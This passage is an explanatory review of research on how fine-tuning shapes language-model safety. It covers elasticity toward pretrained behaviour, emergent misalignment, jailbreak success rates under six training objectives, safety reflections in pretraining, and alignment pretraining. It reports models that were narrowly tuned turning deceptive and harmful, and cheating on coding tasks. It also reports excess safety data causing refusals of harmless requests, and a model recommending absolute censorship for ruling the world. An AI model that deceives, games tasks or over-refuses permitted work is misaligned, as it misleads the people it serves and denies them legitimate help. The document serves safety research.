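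Bach and colleagues also looked directly for elasticity, the tendency of a tuned model to return towards its pretrained distribution. The model trained on the disruptive examples ended up closer to the pretrained model than the one trained on the milder examples (a KL divergence of 0.51 against 0.68) and further from the original assistant (0.14 against 0.06). This is consistent with elasticity, but the comparison is between tuned models, and short answers may resemble ordinary web text for reasons unrelated to safety.

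*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more safety examples to later training doesn't always improve safety, and that adding too many makes a model refuse harmless requests.

### A narrow dataset with broad effects

Light training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the subjects its examples cover. The best-known case is described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026). Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful and deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

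A common explanation is that the training selects a character the model can already play. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to its author being careful and 1% to its author being malicious, and that a malicious author is nine times as likely as a careful one to write a certain kind of insecure code. After three independent examples of such code, the odds of a malicious author have risen by a factor of 729, and the probability is 88%. Since a malicious author would behave badly on other subjects too, a few narrow examples could have broad effects, though fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly.

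This explanation is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, since in both, a small amount of fine-tuning data brings out something the model learned in pretraining. If it is right, a developer who writes a thousand examples is also giving the model evidence about what kind of assistant it is, and flaws in a few of them could affect its behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover.

The effect can be beneficial. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment than one given the same amount of training on standard data. When the 5% covered only health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests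 of cheating on coding tasks.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model trained with the beneficial data deteriorated less than the standard one. Since both had received the same amount of reinforcement learning, the content of the data made the difference. The team has not yet isolated which part was responsible, and the result may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning.

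### Six objectives on the same tasks

A developer can also change the training objective. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six objectives using the same LoRA settings and learning rate. They trained assistants on maths, engineering, law or cybersecurity, with budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, then tested them with five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, averaged over the attacks and training budgets.

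| Objective | How it works | Maths | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Copies the given answer | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| DPO | Prefers a better answer to a worse one | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Conditional | Adds a marker for safe or unsafe text | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Inoculation | Openly asks for bad behaviour in half the prompts | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
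| ORPO | Combines SFT with a preference term | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| KL-regularised | Penalises distance from the starting model | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for bad behaviour in the training prompts. The idea is that a model which has seen such behaviour only on request will not treat it as normal.

Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the choice of training objective had little effect on safety at 25,000 to 50,000 tokens but a large effect from about 200,000. As training on maths continued, vulnerability to one well-known jailbreak rose fastest with SFT and DPO and slowest with ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, 8.7% of attacks succeeded and 60.0% of the maths problems were solved with ORPO, compared with 9.3% and 73.5% with inoculation.

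The averages in the table support a weaker conclusion. The margins of error are between one and two points, so most of the differences could be noise. On maths, plain SFT was safer on average than inoculation or the KL penalty, which fits poorly with the claim that those two methods protect a model. ORPO does stand out on maths, but like DPO, it was trained on pairs that included unsafe answers to avoid, so its data contained safety information that plain SFT's lacked.

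The results on personality are clearer. The team asked the models questions designed to detect narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. With SFT, DPO and inoculation, agreement with these traits rose noticeably at budgets of 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, even though the models were trained only on correct maths. With ORPO and the KL penalty, it did not change significantly at any budget. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias mostly stayed stable under every objective.

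This gives light fine-tuning a limited advantage. Someone who adapts an assistant that already behaves well can keep the risk low by training it briefly, whichever loss they use, but they need to choose the loss more carefully for a longer run. Neither finding shows how much SFT it takes to establish good behaviour in a base model.

### Teaching the behaviour before fine-tuning

If later training pulls a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, a developer could try to improve that behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* does this by inserting safety reflections, which are short verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", into the pretraining text after every hundred words or so. If a passage is unsafe, the verdict also names the type of harm, and the text then stops. For the study, Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and then used the same format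 in supervised fine-tuning.

They argue that removing unsafe text is not enough, because a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They trained small models on statements about an artificial world of drugs and effects, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", but removed all statements about how to cause heart failure. After further harmless fine-tuning, the models still gave harmful answers to 43.2% of harmful requests. Removing every mention of an unsafe effect nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy on safe questions from about 73% to 54%. Safety reflections reduced harmful answers to 2.2% while keeping accuracy at 75%.

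On real text, the team fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. The model gave harmful answers to none of the test requests after the maths training and to 7% after the harmful training, compared with over 75% for two models without regular reflections. A model that had learned to reflect only during post-training also kept the habit after the maths training, but soon lost it during the harmful training. The habit was more durable when taught in pretraining, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was because of the earlier stage or the vast number of examples.

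These results depended on two measures taken during fine-tuning. The team mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new data and changed the prompt format so that every answer began with a reflection. Without these measures, harmful answers rose to 20.75% after the maths training and 79.5% after the harmful training. A company that controls its own fine-tuning service could apply both measures, but one that releases its weights can't make others apply them.

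In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included about 1% synthetic documents, such as news stories and textbook chapters, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action. On questions matched to the documents, the base model chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for one pretrained without the documents. On questions from a textbook that had no matching documents, the figures were 6% and 40%.

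Both models then received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra documents still chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time against 34%). The extra documents lowered average performance on seven capability tests by about four points. The post-training data targeted risks such as toxic language more than the deception and power-seeking in the test, so better-matched SFT might have narrowed the gap.

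Adding 500 million tokens of the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training had a similar effect to including them throughout. The rates after post-training were 15.2% and 13.2% respectively, both without the special prompt. The form of the training may therefore matter as much as how early it comes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also finds that behaviour survives later harmless SFT better after midtraining than after alignment SFT alone. Mixing in text written by the model had a similar benefit.

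Tice and colleagues tested durability by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models kept roughly the behaviour they had at the end of post-training, whichever data they were pretrained on, and showed no sign of elasticity. This is the best evidence here that heavily post-trained behaviour can last. But some of the later data had the same multiple-choice format as the test, which may have helped preserve the behaviour, and none of the data opposed it.

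However, when the team fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport, all of them became broadly misaligned. The model pretrained on stories of well-behaved AIs did no better than the others. After training on the financial advice, it answered a question about ruling the world by recommending absolute censorship.

This work may justify light fine-tuning in a new way, at least for harmless adaptation. If the base model already tends to behave well, a developer has less to change and more reason to stay close to the pretrained distribution. But Tice and colleagues followed their pretraining with millions of SFT examples and did not test whether a thousand would have been enough.
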